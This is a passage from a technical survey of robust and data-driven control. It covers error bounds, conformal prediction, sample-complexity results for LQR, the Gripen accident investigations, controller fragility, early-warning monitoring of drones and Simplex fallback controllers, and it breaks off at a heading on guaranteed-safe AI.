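The bootstrap creates many artificial data sets by resampling the original one, fits a model to each and uses the spread of the fitted models as the uncertainty set. It does not require a distribution of plants, but it does assume that the data are representative and that the model has the right form. In Ljung's example, every refitted first-order model would omit the same lag, so the set could be small and still exclude the plant.

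Error bounds estimated from ensembles of neural networks have a similar weakness, because networks trained on the same data can make similar predictions that are all wrong. *Providing Safety Assurances for Systems with Unknown Dynamics* (Wang, Borquez and Bansal, 2024) trains several networks to predict a system's motion and uses their average as the nominal model. At each state, the assumed error bound is a constant multiple of the standard deviation between the networks' predictions. If the real error stays within these bounds everywhere, a robust controller keeps the system safe when it starts in any of a calculated set of states. The method was tested on a simulated pendulum and a small wheeled robot. But the constant is a tuning parameter, and the paper calls the measure heuristic.

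### Conformal prediction

Conformal prediction sets the size of the error bound from past prediction errors, without assuming that they follow a particular distribution. *Conformal Robust Control of Linear Systems* (Patel, Rayan and Tewari, 2024) applies it to cases where engineers need a controller for a new design, such as an airfoil, before building the design. Patel and colleagues presented the paper at AISTATS 2026, a conference on artificial intelligence and statistics.

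The method starts with 1,000 simulated designs and estimates the matrices A and B for each from its recorded motion. A neural network learns from 800 of the designs to predict these matrices from the design parameters, and the other 200 are used to measure its errors. To cover 95 per cent of new designs, the method takes the 191st smallest of the 200 errors as the radius of a ball around each new prediction. The error on a new design is equally likely to have any of the 201 possible ranks among the 200 measured errors, so it falls within the radius with probability at least 191/201, or about 95 per cent. A gradient method then looks for the controller with the lowest worst-case LQR cost over the ball.

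The table compares this method with H-infinity control at the better of two standard settings, using 1,000 new designs for each system. The extra cost is the median increase over the cost of the optimal controller for the true plant, counting only designs that stabilised the plant.

| System | Unstable cases, conformal | Unstable cases, H-infinity | Extra cost, conformal | Extra cost, H-infinity |
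| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Airfoil | 26.7% | 89.1% | 0.1% | not reported |
| Load positioning | 7.2% | 39.8% | 0.1% | 22.9% |
| Pendulum on a rotating arm | 66.6% | 67.3% | 14.6% | 10.6% |
| DC microgrid | 40.7% | 6.5% | 0.0% | 0.1% |
| Nuclear plant | 55.5% | 53.4% | 24.1% | 553.4% |

The H-infinity controllers guarded against outside disturbances but had no description of the errors in A and B, so this is not a comparison with a full robust design. The conformal controllers also failed far more often than the theory suggests. If a set contains the true plant 95 per cent of the time, a controller that stabilises every plant in the set can fail at most 5 per cent of the time. Patel and colleagues report that their sets had the intended coverage, so the likely explanation is that the algorithm often returned controllers that did not stabilise the whole set. They know of no efficient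 way to enforce that requirement.

As the paper describes the calibration data, each simulated plant runs under one fixed gain without a test signal, so the data cannot determine A and B separately. The coverage proof, however, assumes that its estimates of A and B differ from the true matrices by random errors with mean zero.

The 95 per cent guarantee depends on exchangeability, which means that reordering the calibration cases and the new case would not change their joint probability distribution. Independent random draws from one population are exchangeable. Exchangeability fails when an optimiser selects a design for its unusually good predicted performance, because the selection may favour designs for which the prediction is too optimistic.

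A new controller can break exchangeability in the same way when the calibration errors were recorded with an earlier controller running. Suppose an engineer uses the wrong model x⁺ = 0.15x − 0.5u for the plant x⁺ = 1.2x + u and records prediction errors under u = −0.7x. Without noise, every error is zero, so conformal prediction gives a radius of zero at any level of coverage. The engineer then changes the controller to u = −1.2x. From x = 1, the model predicts a next state of 0.75, but the plant goes to 0. The engineer can't detect this difference from the old errors, only from new data collected with the new controller running.

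## Learning to control an unknown system with finite data

A bound on model error helps only if some controller can tolerate an error of that size. Researchers in control and machine learning have therefore studied estimation and design together, asking how much data an engineer needs to find a stabilising controller and how much performance the remaining error costs. Most of their theorems concern the linear quadratic regulator (LQR) for a plant

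x⁺ = Ax + Bu + w,

whose state the engineer can measure but whose matrices A and B are unknown.

Recht's *Coarse-ID Control* gives the invented example of a data centre with three server racks. Without cooling, each rack's temperature deviation grows by 1 per cent per step, and neighbouring racks warm each other slightly. Electricity is expensive, so the cost function penalises cooling 1,000 times as heavily as temperature. A model fitted to a short record may wrongly show one rack cooling by itself. The optimal controller for that model hardly cools the rack, which then overheats.

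### Coarse-ID control

*On the Sample Complexity of the Linear Quadratic Regulator* (Dean, Mania and colleagues, 2017) proposes a three-step method called Coarse-ID control.

1. The engineer runs N short experiments from x = 0 with random Gaussian inputs, and chooses the estimates Â and B̂ that minimise the squared one-step prediction errors.
2. The engineer calculates limits ε_A and ε_B on the errors in Â and B̂ that hold with high probability.
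3. A computer designs a controller that stabilises every plant within those limits.

For the second step, Dean and colleagues prove that, with probability at least 1 − δ,

‖B̂ − B‖ ≤ 16(σ_w/σ_u)√((n + 2p) ln(36/δ)/N),

where n is the number of states, p the number of inputs, and σ_w and σ_u the standard deviations of the noise and the test inputs. The bound for A has √λ in place of σ_u, where λ measures how strongly the inputs and noise excite the least excited direction of the state. The proof uses only the last step of each experiment, which makes the data points independent.

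This bound is too loose to use directly. For three racks with σ_w = σ_u, it guarantees an error in B of at most 0.1 with 95 per cent confidence only after about 1.5 million experiments. In their simulations, Dean and colleagues instead used the bootstrap, which gave limits typically about twice the true errors.

The third step uses system-level synthesis. Under the control u = Kx, a unit disturbance changes the state k steps later by Φ_x(k) = (A + BK)^(k−1) and the control by Φ_u(k) = KΦ_x(k). The powers of A + BK make a direct search over K non-convex. System-level synthesis searches over the responses themselves, which only have to satisfy the linear equations

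Φ_x(1) = I,  Φ_x(k + 1) = ÂΦ_x(k) + B̂Φ_u(k).

The controller then follows from the responses. On the real plant, the estimation errors Δ_A and Δ_B create an extra feedback path with transfer function Δ_AΦ_x + Δ_BΦ_u. By the small-gain theorem, the loop is stable if the norm of this path is below 1. The computer keeps the norm below some γ < 1 and minimises the square root of the model's cost, divided by 1 − γ. This quantity is an upper bound on the square root of the real cost. For each γ the problem is convex, and it becomes finite-dimensional if the responses end after a fixed number of steps.

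For example, suppose the temperature deviation x of a single rack follows x⁺ = 1.01x + u + w. If the coefficient of x is estimated as 0.95, the LQR gain for that model is 0.009, and the real deviation grows by about 0.1 per cent per step. If the design allows for an estimation error of up to 0.07, the small-gain condition requires a gain above 0.02, which stabilises the real rack.

### What the guarantee depends on

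Combining the steps, Dean and colleagues show that the relative increase in cost over the optimal controller is at most a constant times

σ_w · ‖Φ\*‖∞ · (1/√λ + ‖K\*‖/σ_u) · √((n + p) ln(1/δ)/N),

provided N is large enough. Here K\* is the optimal gain, and Φ\* is the transfer function from disturbances to the state under that gain.

The last factor halves when the engineer quadruples the data, and grows only with the square root of the number of states and inputs. The factor in brackets describes how hard the plant is to estimate. An error in B matters more when K\* is large, because the controller then relies more on the actuator. The norm of Φ\* is large when even the best loop recovers slowly from disturbances or amplifies them. Dean and colleagues point out a tension between these terms, since a heavily damped plant is easy to control but hard to excite, and the reverse is true of an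 unstable one.

They tested the method on the three racks using six-step experiments, repeating the identification 100 times for each amount of data. After 60 experiments, the LQR controller for the estimated model stabilised the real plant in only about 80 of the 100 repetitions. When it did, it often had a lower cost than the robust controllers. But the ordinary LQR calculation didn't show when its controller would fail, whereas the robust calculation turns out to have no solution if the error limits are too large.

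The robust design was also more cautious than necessary. When Dean and colleagues fixed γ at 0.999, which enforces stability and otherwise optimises the model's cost, the controllers performed nearly ten times better than those from the search over γ. Dean and colleagues have no sample-size guarantee for this version.

### Using the estimate as if it were true

Certainty equivalence is the simpler method of designing the optimal controller for the estimated model and ignoring the error. The table shows this method applied to the single rack, whose true coefficient is 1.01, assuming the engineer knows B exactly.

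| Estimated coefficient | LQR gain for the estimate | Extra cost on the real plant |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 1.005 | 0.036 | 1.7% |
| 1.00 | 0.031 | 7.3% |
| 0.98 | 0.017 | 108% |
| 0.95 | 0.009 | unstable |

The cost is at its minimum at the optimal gain, so a small change in the gain has no first-order effect, and halving a small error cuts the extra cost by a factor of about four. *Certainty Equivalence is Efficient for Linear Quadratic Control* (Mania, Tu and Recht, 2019) proves that the extra cost is of order ε² in general, where ε is the error in the matrices. The earlier guarantee for Coarse-ID control was of order ε. Since ε usually shrinks like 1/√N, the newer guarantee falls like 1/N and the earlier one like 1/√N. The paper also proves a quadratic rate for LQG, but this rate does not remove the fragility of LQG designs, because the constant in front of ε² depends on the plant.

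The difference matters when the controller has to learn while it runs. The usual measure is regret, the total extra cost over T steps compared with the optimal controller. Suppose the controller adds test noise of variance σ² to its commands. The noise costs about σ²T in total, and the squared estimation error is about 1/(σ²T). With a quadratic rate, the regret is therefore roughly

σ²T + 1/σ²,

which is smallest at σ² = 1/√T and then grows like √T. With the linear rate, the same calculation gives T^(2/3). Over a million steps, the two growth terms are 1,000 and 10,000.

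Simchowitz and Foster (2020), in *Naive Exploration is Optimal for Online LQR*, prove that the best possible regret in general grows like √(p²nT), up to logarithmic factors, and that certainty equivalence with added noise achieves it. Their lower bound uses the plants (A − EK, B + E) from the previous section, which are indistinguishable from (A, B) under u = Kx. To tell them apart, a controller has to deviate from its current best gain, which adds to its regret.

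### When data are few

Certainty equivalence has the better guarantee only when the estimation error is small. Mania and colleagues stress that guaranteeing its stability requires a much smaller error than the robust design does. The roughly 20 failures in Dean and colleagues' experiment occurred before the estimates were that accurate.

Fujinami, Lee and colleagues (2025) prove in *Domain Randomization is Sample Efficient for Linear Quadratic Control* that the extra cost also falls like 1/N for a robust controller that minimises the largest extra cost over an ellipsoid of likely plants. The older 1/√N guarantee was therefore not a limit on robust control itself. Their bound is still larger than the one for certainty equivalence, by a factor of up to the number of unknown coefficients, which is 18 for the three racks. They conjecture that some loss is unavoidable.

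The theorems also differ in how much data they need before they apply. Let P be the solution of the LQR Riccati equation, which is large for plants whose optimal LQR cost is high. The requirement for certainty equivalence grows like ‖P‖¹⁰, so doubling ‖P‖ multiplies it by 1,024. The requirement for robust control can grow as slowly as ‖P‖⁴, in which case doubling ‖P‖ multiplies it by 16, but for plants that are hard to stabilise robustly it can be as large as the requirement for certainty equivalence. These are sufficient conditions, so the methods may work with far less data. The practical disadvantage of the robust method is that it requires solving matrix inequalities, which takes a lot of computation for large systems.

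### Plants that take exponentially many samples

Some factors in the bounds above can grow exponentially with n, even though the bounds' explicit dependence on n is mild. *Learning to Control Linear Systems can be Hard* (Tsiamis, Ziemann and colleagues, 2022) demonstrates this with a chain of n states. The input drives the last state, each state drives the one before it with strength μ < 1, and the first state is on the edge of instability. Noise enters only at the first state.

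Two such plants differ only in the sign of the final link. A gain that stabilises one cannot stabilise the other, so the engineer must learn the sign. But a command shrinks by a factor of μ at every link, and after 19 links with μ = 0.5 only two millionths of it remains. Tsiamis and colleagues prove that, with test inputs of average power σ_u², any method that finds a stabilising controller with probability 1 − δ for every plant in a class containing such chains needs at least

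N ≥ (1/(2σ_u²)) · (1/μ)^(2κ−2) · ((1 − μ)/μ)² · ln(1/(3δ))

samples. The controllability index κ is the number of steps an input needs to influence every state, and equals n for the chain. With μ = 0.5, σ_u = 1 and δ = 0.05, the minimum is 243 samples for κ = 5, about 249,000 for κ = 10 and about 260 billion for κ = 20.

Stronger inputs would help, but *Linear Systems can be Hard to Learn* (2021) shows that the required input energy can grow exponentially instead. Noise that reaches every state can make the plants constructed in *On the Hardness of Learning to Stabilize Linear Systems* (2023) easy to identify, but the number of samples needed to stabilise them still grows exponentially with n.

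These are worst cases within a class of plants. Tsiamis and colleagues also prove an upper bound that is exponential only in κ, if every link has at least a known minimum strength. A plant with many states but enough actuators to reach them all within a few steps can therefore be easy to learn. Without that minimum, no finite number of samples is enough for the whole class, because the link whose sign matters could be arbitrarily weak.

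### Designing directly from data

An engineer can also skip estimating A and B by using a result that Jan Willems and colleagues published in 2005, now known as the fundamental lemma. It applies to a noise-free record from a controllable linear plant with n states. If the recorded input varied enough, every possible trajectory of length L is a weighted sum of the record's length-L segments. The input varied enough if it is persistently exciting of order n + L, which means that the matrix whose columns are the input's segments of length n + L has linearly independent rows. The record can then replace the model in predictions, but the engineer needs an upper limit on n to know whether the input varied enough.

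De Persis and Tesi, in *Formulas for Data-driven Control* (2019), turn the idea into a design method. Let the columns of X₀ and U₀ be the measured states and inputs, and let the columns of X₁ be the states one step later. Without noise, X₁ = AX₀ + BU₀. If a matrix G satisfies X₀G = I and U₀G = K, multiplying by G gives

A + BK = X₁G.

The closed loop now depends only on data. To find a stabilising gain, a computer looks for a matrix Q such that X₀Q is symmetric and

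[X₀Q, X₁Q; (X₁Q)ᵀ, X₀Q] > 0,

where "> 0" means positive definite. This is a linear matrix inequality, and the gain is K = U₀Q(X₀Q)⁻¹.

Starting from x = 1, the plant x⁺ = 1.2x + u moves to 1.2 under the input 0 and then to 0.44 under the input −1. These two steps give the states X₀ = [1, 1.2], the inputs U₀ = [0, −1] and the next states X₁ = [1.2, 0.44]. The weights G = [−0.44; 1.2] give X₀G = 1, U₀G = −1.2 and X₁G = 0. It follows from the data that u = −1.2x brings the state to zero in one step.

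With noise, X₁ also includes a matrix of unknown disturbances W₀, so the true closed loop is (X₁ − W₀)G. If each disturbance in the example is at most 0.1 in magnitude, the closed-loop factor is at most 0.1 × (0.44 + 1.2) = 0.164 in magnitude, so the system is still stable. The guarantee again needs a prior bound on the disturbance. *Data-Driven Stabilizing and Robust Control of Discrete-Time Linear Systems* (2022) treats the harder case in which the recorded states and inputs also contain errors.

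Sometimes the data are too poor to identify the plant but still good enough to control it. Henk van Waarde, Kanat Camlibel and colleagues call data informative for a task if one controller achieves the task for every plant that could have produced the data. Suppose the only measurement is that state x = 1 and input u = −1 led to the next state x⁺ = 0.2. Any plant x⁺ = ax + bu with a − b = 0.2 fits, so neither coefficient is known. But the controller u = −x gives x⁺ = (a − b)x = 0.2x for all these plants, so this one measurement is informative for stabilisation.

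### Moving through consistent models

Coarse-ID control fails if the initial set of plants is too large for any single controller. *Online Robust Control of Nonlinear Systems with Large Uncertainty* (Ho, Le and colleagues, 2021) lets the controller change as data arrive. At each step, the algorithm selects a model that fits all the data so far and applies a robust controller for that model. The models may be nonlinear, but they must come from a known family that has bounded parameters and includes the true plant.

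They call a step a mistake if the plant violates its requirements at that step. Suppose the robust controller makes at most M mistakes when the selected parameters stay within ρ of the true ones. Suppose also that the total movement of the selected parameters is at most γ times the diameter D of the parameter set. Then the algorithm makes at most

M(2γD/ρ + 1)

mistakes, however long it runs. The reason is that a selected model fits the past data, so the plant has behaved as that model could have. Any stretch in which the selection moves only a little therefore contains at most M mistakes, and the limit on total movement limits the number of such stretches.

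The theorem does not specify when the mistakes will occur. It also requires an efficient rule for selecting models. Such rules exist if the parameters consistent with the data always form a convex set, but otherwise the available bound can grow exponentially with the number of parameters. In 900 simulations of swinging up a pole on a cart, with varied parameters, noise and disturbances, Ho and colleagues found that the algorithm performed only slightly worse than an optimal controller that knew the true model.

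Ho (2026), in *Consistent Model Chasing Is Minimax Optimal*, solves a simple case exactly. The plant is x⁺ = ax + u + w, starting at 0, with a disturbance |w| ≤ 1 and an unknown constant a between −Δ and Δ. For Δ ≥ 1, no fixed linear gain stabilizes the plant for every possible a. The best controller tracks the interval of values of a that fit the data and acts as if a were the interval's midpoint. It limits |x| to 1 + Δ, and no other controller can guarantee a lower peak.

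Suppose Δ = 3 and a = 3. A disturbance of 1 moves the state to 1 without revealing anything about a. The midpoint of the possible values of a is still 0, so the controller does nothing, and a second disturbance of 1 takes the state to 4. Only a = 3 can explain this jump, so from then on the controller cancels the growth exactly. The general theorem of 2021 gives a much more conservative bound of about 638 on the same controller's peak.

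This controller never adds test noise. Ho proves that a test signal makes the worst-case peak larger, because the unknown plant amplifies the signal before the controller can use what it reveals. In the LQR problem, however, adding noise achieves the slowest possible growth in regret. The two results use different criteria, since regret averages the effect of exploration over a long run and the peak measures only the worst moment.

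### Domain randomization

Engineers who train robot controllers in simulation often use domain randomization, which varies the simulator's masses, friction or other parameters at random. The training algorithm minimises average cost over the sampled plants, so it needs neither a worst-case search nor matrix inequalities.

For LQR, Fujinami and colleagues prove that domain randomization can achieve the same 1/N rate as certainty equivalence if the engineer samples plants uniformly from the confidence ellipsoid around the estimate. Minimising the average cost over these plants also provides some robustness. Over an infinite horizon, an unstable loop has infinite cost, so a controller with finite average cost must stabilise almost every plant in the distribution. Finite simulations weaken this protection because even an unstable loop then has a finite cost. Fujinami and colleagues conjecture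 that domain randomization needs less data than certainty equivalence but more than robust control before it becomes reliable, and their numerical experiments support this.

Average cost is not a convex function of the gain, so training might not find the best controller. Nguyen-Le and Matni (2026), in *On Globally Optimal Stochastic Policy Gradient Methods for Domain Randomized LQR Synthesis*, prove that gradient descent that samples new plants at each step can get arbitrarily close to the optimum. In their experiments, this method produced better controllers than training on a fixed sample with the same amount of computation. *Policy Iteration for Domain Randomized Linear Quadratic Systems* (2026) gives a different algorithm that preserves stability and never increases the average cost over its sample.

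The conditions for global convergence are strict. Nguyen-Le and Matni assume a first controller that stabilises every plant in the set, and they limit the set's diameter to at most

1/(50,000 · max(‖θ‖, 1) · J⁶),

where ‖θ‖ is the size of the largest plant matrices and J is the optimal cost for a plant in the set. Under their scaling J is at least 1, so the diameter can never exceed 0.00002. The theorem therefore does not explain why the method works in robotics with much wider variation.

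### Assumptions and unmodeled dynamics

| Method | Assumed plant | Assumed disturbances | Needed at the start |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Coarse-ID control | linear, known order, state measured | Gaussian | experiments that restart from rest |
| Certainty equivalence while running | linear, known order, state measured | Gaussian | usually a stabilising first gain |
| De Persis and Tesi's design | linear, known order, state measured | none, or within a known bound | a sufficiently varied record |
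| Consistent-model chasing | a known family, possibly nonlinear | within a known bound | bounded parameters and a robust controller for each model |
| Domain randomization, 2026 gradient theorem | linear, known order, state measured | Gaussian | a small set and a gain that stabilises all of it |

None of the sample-size guarantees for linear plants covers dynamics that the fitted model leaves out. Suppose that only 40 per cent of each command takes effect at once and the rest arrives one step late:

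x⁺ = 0.9x + 0.4u + 0.6u₋,

where u₋ is the previous input. An engineer who fits x⁺ = ax + bu to an unlimited record with independent random inputs and little noise obtains a = 0.948 and b = 0.4. The control u = −2.37x would bring this model to zero in one step, but on the real plant it causes an oscillation that grows by 19 per cent per step. Meanwhile the calculated error limits shrink towards zero, because the formulas treat the late part of each command as noise. As with the Rohrs counterexamples, the fault lies in the form of the model. The engineer could detect it by checking whether the prediction errors depend on earlier inputs.

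The robust step of Coarse-ID control can tolerate some unmodeled dynamics. Dean and colleagues note that it uses only limits on how strongly the errors amplify x and u. The errors can be nonlinear and change from step to step, and under the small-gain theorem they can also have memory. In the example, an engineer who knew that up to 60 per cent of a command might arrive late could include this in ε_B and design a safe, slower controller. But the 60 per cent figure would have to come from knowledge of the actuator or a separate test.

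Consistent-model chasing tolerates unmodeled effects that fit within its disturbance bound, but not every change in the plant. Ho shows that if the parameter a can vary from step to step, no controller can guarantee a finite peak once Δ reaches 1, because old data no longer restrict its current value. Domain randomization can include delays or vibration modes if the engineer adds them to the simulator, but the 2026 theorems cover only variation in A and B.

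## What happens when reality lies outside the assumed set

A robustness proof can be free of mistakes and the loop can still fail, because the plant or the controller in service differs from the one in the proof. There are five main ways this can happen:

- The error is of the assumed kind but exceeds its bound, like the delay of 0.2 seconds that destabilised a loop certified for 0.1.
- The error is of a kind the set excludes, like the lag that the designer of the Rohrs controller left out.
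- An actuator reaches its limit, so the loop is no longer linear.
- Damage or a new operating regime changes the plant.
- The controller that runs is not quite the one the engineer analysed.

Accidents often combine several of these. The third X-15 broke up after an electrical fault, a spin and saturation. The best-documented case, the Swedish JAS 39 Gripen, also combined several.

### The Gripen accidents

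The Gripen fighter is unstable without its flight computer. A prototype crashed on landing in February 1989, and the first production aircraft crashed in August 1993 during a display over Stockholm. The same pilot flew both and survived. In *Rapport ML 1993:3* (1993), Sweden's accident investigation board, Statens haverikommission, attributes both crashes to deficiencies in the control system.

In 1993 the pilot was coming out of a slow left turn at about 300 kilometres per hour. The aircraft's angle of attack had averaged 21.7°, above the display limit of 20°. Beyond 20° an automatic roll trim switches off, so he had to hold the stick about 2° to the right. To level the wings he moved the stick about as far as in rehearsal, but because it started off-centre, it reached its stop, and the aircraft rolled faster than before. He corrected, and the control surfaces began to move at their maximum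 rate.

From then on the aircraft responded later and later to the stick, and his corrections fed an oscillation in roll and pitch. The stabilising system needed the same control surfaces, and its commands added to his. The aircraft became uncontrollable about 2.5 seconds after he began to level the wings. He ejected unhurt, and the aircraft fell on an island in the city, where about 15 people reported injuries.

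A rate limit is harmful mainly because it delays the control surface's motion. If the computer commands a sine wave that at its steepest is 2.2 times as fast as the surface can move, the surface traces a triangular wave that lags the command by 45°, and its motion at the commanded frequency is only 57 per cent of the commanded size. *Phase compensation of rate limiters in unstable aircraft* (Rundqwist and Ståhl-Gunnarsson, 1996) gives 45° as the typical phase margin of a fighter like the Gripen, so an aircraft with an adequate linear margin can lose it in a single large manoeuvre. The paper's remedy, developed at Saab, the Gripen's manufacturer, compensates for the phase shift that rate limiting causes.

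The accident also involved a bound that was too small. Saab had found during development that the aircraft could stall, but judged the margin sufficient because it expected no pilot to steer in a way that would use it up. Its own tests gave some reason to doubt this. In landings through similar turbulence, three test pilots scored 14, 24 and 11 on a measure of stick activity in real flight, but only 10, 7 and 2 in the simulator. Statens haverikommission considers Saab's judgement reasonable, but says Saab should have analysed the problem more deeply given what it already knew about oscillations under rate limits.

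The production aircraft also differed from the test aircraft. It was lighter, its stick needed less force, and the stick's wider travel allowed faster rolls than engineers had tested with that version of the software. The board could not determine the effect of each difference, but concluded that together they had influenced the accident. In later simulations, the aircraft stalled at angles of attack well below 20°, so staying within the display limit would not have removed the danger.

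AGARD, NATO's aerospace research advisory group, introduced a workshop on pilot-induced oscillation by saying that problems like the Gripen's still often occurred in new aircraft. It blamed the power and responsiveness of modern control systems, which make those systems susceptible to delays, rate limits and saturation.

### Errors in the controller itself

Every real controller differs slightly from its design, because computers round numbers and electronic components have tolerances. In *Robust, fragile, or optimal?*, Keel and Bhattacharyya (1997) gave examples of H2 (the family that includes LQG), H-infinity and μ designs in which vanishingly small changes to the controller's coefficients destabilise the loop. They noted that these loops usually also had extremely poor gain and phase margins.

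In one example, a controller for the plant (s − 1)/((s − 2)(s + 1)) is designed only to tolerate the largest possible increase in gain. It tolerates an increase by a factor of 3.5, but a decrease of 0.08 per cent makes the loop unstable. Moreira and Basilio (2007), in *Fragility problem revisited*, calculate that the controller's coefficients can vary by only 0.0377 per cent. They then minimise the peak of |S| instead, which is also an H-infinity problem, and obtain a controller whose coefficients can vary by 14.2 per cent.

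The gain margins almost fully explain both figures. If every coefficient in the new controller's numerator shrinks by 14.2 per cent and every one in its denominator grows by as much, the gain falls to 0.75 of its design value, which is the lower limit for stability. A routine check of the margins would therefore have shown that the design was fragile. Part of the difficulty also comes from the plant, because with an unstable pole at 2 and a zero at 1, no controller can bring the peak of |S| below 3.

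Another example, a μ-synthesis controller for a magnetic suspension, looked far more fragile than it was. Keel and Bhattacharyya treated its coefficients as a vector and divided the length of the smallest destabilising change by the length of that vector, which gave a tolerance of about 1.5 × 10⁻¹³ per cent. But the coefficients range from about 1,500 to 8 × 10¹⁷, and the destabilising change is almost entirely an 80 per cent reduction in the smallest one. When Moreira and Basilio let every coefficient vary by the same percentage, the limit was 6.58 per cent.

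Pertti Mäkilä had already replied in *Comments on "Robust, fragile, or optimal?"* (Mäkilä, Keel and Bhattacharyya, 1998) that the problem was well known, came from poorly chosen examples and was easy to fix by changing the optimisation criterion. He also related it to the form in which engineers build the controller. A digital filter with three equal lags shows why the form matters. Written as a single polynomial, its denominator is

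z³ − 2.97z² + 2.9403z − 0.970299 = (z − 0.99)³.

A digital filter is stable if all the roots of its characteristic polynomial have magnitude below 1. When a filter has three roots at 0.99, the polynomial's last coefficient is 0.970299 in magnitude. Rounding it to 0.9703, a change of about one part in a million, moves one root to exactly 1. If the engineer instead builds the filter as three simple stages in series, each with the coefficient 0.99, a coefficient must be wrong by about 1 per cent to move a root to 1.

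The replies answer the charge that H-infinity methods are inherently fragile. The narrower warning still holds, because an optimiser given one criterion can sacrifice everything that criterion omits, as LQG does.

### Gentle decline or sudden collapse

A guarantee gives no information about plants or signals outside its set. Consider two loops:

dx/dt = −0.5x + u, with u = −0.5x,

dx/dt = x + u, with u = −2x.

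Both loops reduce to dx/dt = −x, so the same proof shows that both are stable for small deviations. If each actuator can only apply forces between −1 and 1, the first loop still returns to zero from every starting point, though more slowly from far away. The second diverges once x exceeds 1, because the strongest possible correction is then weaker than the growth. Stein states the general rule that loops with unstable components "are only locally stable."

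Statens haverikommission describes the Gripen's behaviour as binary. In an older aircraft, the pilot can tell from stick forces, noise and vibration that a limit is near. The Gripen gave only weak signals of this kind and handled normally until it suddenly became uncontrollable, which the board calls a "cliff-effect". Because the stabilising system masked these signs, the pilot, who was best placed to react, had little warning of the limit.

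Damage can have the same effect. In *Early warning signals for loss of control*, Van Beers, Scheffer and colleagues (2025) cut the tips off the propellers of small four-rotor drones. With 10 per cent of one blade missing, their autonomous drone followed its path almost as well as an intact one. At 15 per cent it sometimes shot upwards out of control in demanding flights, and at 30 per cent it did so consistently. Vibration from the damaged blade distorted the accelerometer readings, so the controller overcorrected. A similar drone whose controller relies less on accelerometers could still hover with 55 per cent of a blade missing.

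They also cite the January 2021 crash of Sriwijaya Air flight 182. According to their summary of the official report, faults accumulated, and the control systems overcompensated and reacted late.

### Margins and flight tests

According to Grauer, flight-control standards typically require 45° of phase margin and 6 decibels of gain margin in each direction, meaning that the loop gain can double or halve. These levels are meant for the whole service life of a generic military aircraft. The X-59 could not easily meet them at some of its planned speeds and altitudes, so engineers derived lower requirements for its mission.

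A required margin is still a bound, chosen from experience, on changes in a linear loop. Flight tests can reveal effects outside that description, and engineers widen the permitted envelope in stages to meet such effects gradually. But the tests must resemble real use. Statens haverikommission found that Saab's validation of the Gripen's handling relied on ground simulation, and that few test flights had resembled squadron flying. It proposed that, after changes to the control system, realistic tactical flights be added in each newly opened part of the envelope.

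### Monitoring a loop in service

Smith and Doyle's validation test can show during operation that the guarantee no longer applies, but a warning helps only if it comes in time. The Gripen's warning that its control surfaces were rate-limited reached the pilot after he had lost control. Its designers had delayed all warnings by about one second to suppress false alarms, without analysing how the delay would affect each one.

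Van Beers and colleagues propose a monitor that needs no model. As a loop approaches instability, its slowest mode takes longer to recover from each small disturbance, so successive measurements become more alike. If a mode decays like e^(−λt) and random disturbances drive it, the correlation between samples a time Δ apart is e^(−λΔ). For samples 0.1 seconds apart, the correlation is 0.37 when λ = 10 and 0.90 when λ = 1. Researchers call this effect critical slowing down and have used it to study forests, the climate and depression.

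The drones recorded the speed of each rotor, which reflects both the controller's commands and the state of the hardware. In *Early warning signals for loss of control in complex systems* (*PNAS*, 2026), van Beers and colleagues processed 500 samples per second, removed the slow trend, and computed the correlation between neighbouring samples over 0.6-second windows. They chose the window so that undamaged flights gave values near 0.5.

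The autonomous drone made 247 flights with 0, 10 or 15 per cent damage to one propeller, some of them in the wind of a large fan. The second drone made 120 hovering flights with up to 55 per cent damage. For the first drone, the team took the median correlation for each rotor in each flight and compared damaged with undamaged cases:

| Damage | Chance that a damaged value exceeds an undamaged one | 95 per cent confidence interval |
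| --- | --- | --- |
| none (no difference) | 50% | |
| 10% | 59% | 54–63% |
| 15% | 76% | 72–80% |

The trend is clear across many flights, but a single reading is weak evidence. At 10 per cent damage, an undamaged drone would still give a higher reading than a damaged one about two times in five. Pooling all four rotors understates how sensitive the method could be, since most of the change occurs in the damaged rotor. However, the team computed the indicator after the flights, and all 247 ended without a crash, so the experiment did not test whether an alarm would have prevented a crash.

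The indicator also cannot measure the distance to instability or identify the cause, and it has to be compared with a reading from a healthy drone. If the drone is already close to instability when new, it may fail before the indicator changes noticeably. *Early warning signals* (2013), a review centred on ecology, adds that some rapid shifts happen without any slowing down beforehand, and that the same signal can indicate danger in one system and safety in another.

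Saturation may well be such a case. The two loops in the earlier example recover from small disturbances at the same rate, so their correlations are identical, but one of them cannot recover once x exceeds 1.

### Falling back on a simpler controller

Engineers can also keep a second controller ready. In the Simplex architecture, which Lui Sha and colleagues developed in the 1990s, a complex controller runs the plant while a monitor watches the state. A simpler, verified controller can recover the plant from any state in a known region. The monitor switches to this controller before the state can leave that region, so the complex controller needs no stability proof of its own.

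For the plant dx/dt = x + u with forces limited to 1, the law u = −2x can recover from any state between −1 and 1. If the monitor checks every 0.1 seconds, it must switch before |x| reaches 0.81, because the complex controller could push outwards at full force between checks. If it checked only once per second, the state could go from 0 to 1.72 between checks, and no switching rule would be safe.

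The recovery region is computed from a model, so the architecture still needs a prior bound on the plant. A simple backup is also not automatically more robust. The X-29 carried an analog backup that used only pitch rate as feedback. In Grauer's figures for flight at Mach 0.9, the backup had a lower peak |S| than the main digital controller, 2.0 against 2.7. But its loop gain could fall by only 39 per cent before the aircraft became unstable, compared with 54 per cent for the digital controller.

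### The Harrier flights

Robust designs have also worked on demanding aircraft. In the early 1990s, researchers at Cambridge developed an H-infinity controller for a research Harrier, a jet that can hover. According to *Flight Control Systems*, a "huge gap" at first separated the theory from a usable flight controller. The method produced complicated linear controllers, and it was unclear how to adjust them as flight conditions changed.

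Hyde and Glover (1993), in *Taking H∞ control into flight*, used loop shaping to design the controller for the aircraft's longitudinal motion. They added methods for changing gains with flight conditions and for handling saturated actuators, then tested the result with pilots in a simulator. Hyde, Glover and Shanks (1995), in *VSTOL first flight on an H∞ control law*, report that the first flight and later ones succeeded, and that the technique could shorten design time and improve robustness. The flights are good evidence for H-infinity synthesis as a design tool but weaker evidence for its guarantee, which covers a linear loop and not the gain changes or saturation that the team handled separately.

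The test arrangement did not rely on that guarantee either. FlightGlobal's *Experienced Harrier test pilot John Farley evaluates control concepts* describes a two-seat aircraft in which the rear pilot flew with the experimental computer while a safety pilot in front had standard Harrier controls. The computer had full authority over almost everything that moved the aircraft, and could have sent it out of control before the safety pilot could notice and disconnect the computer. The team therefore had to design the whole installation so that safety did not depend on the experimental controller.

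## What robust control implies for guaranteed-safe AI

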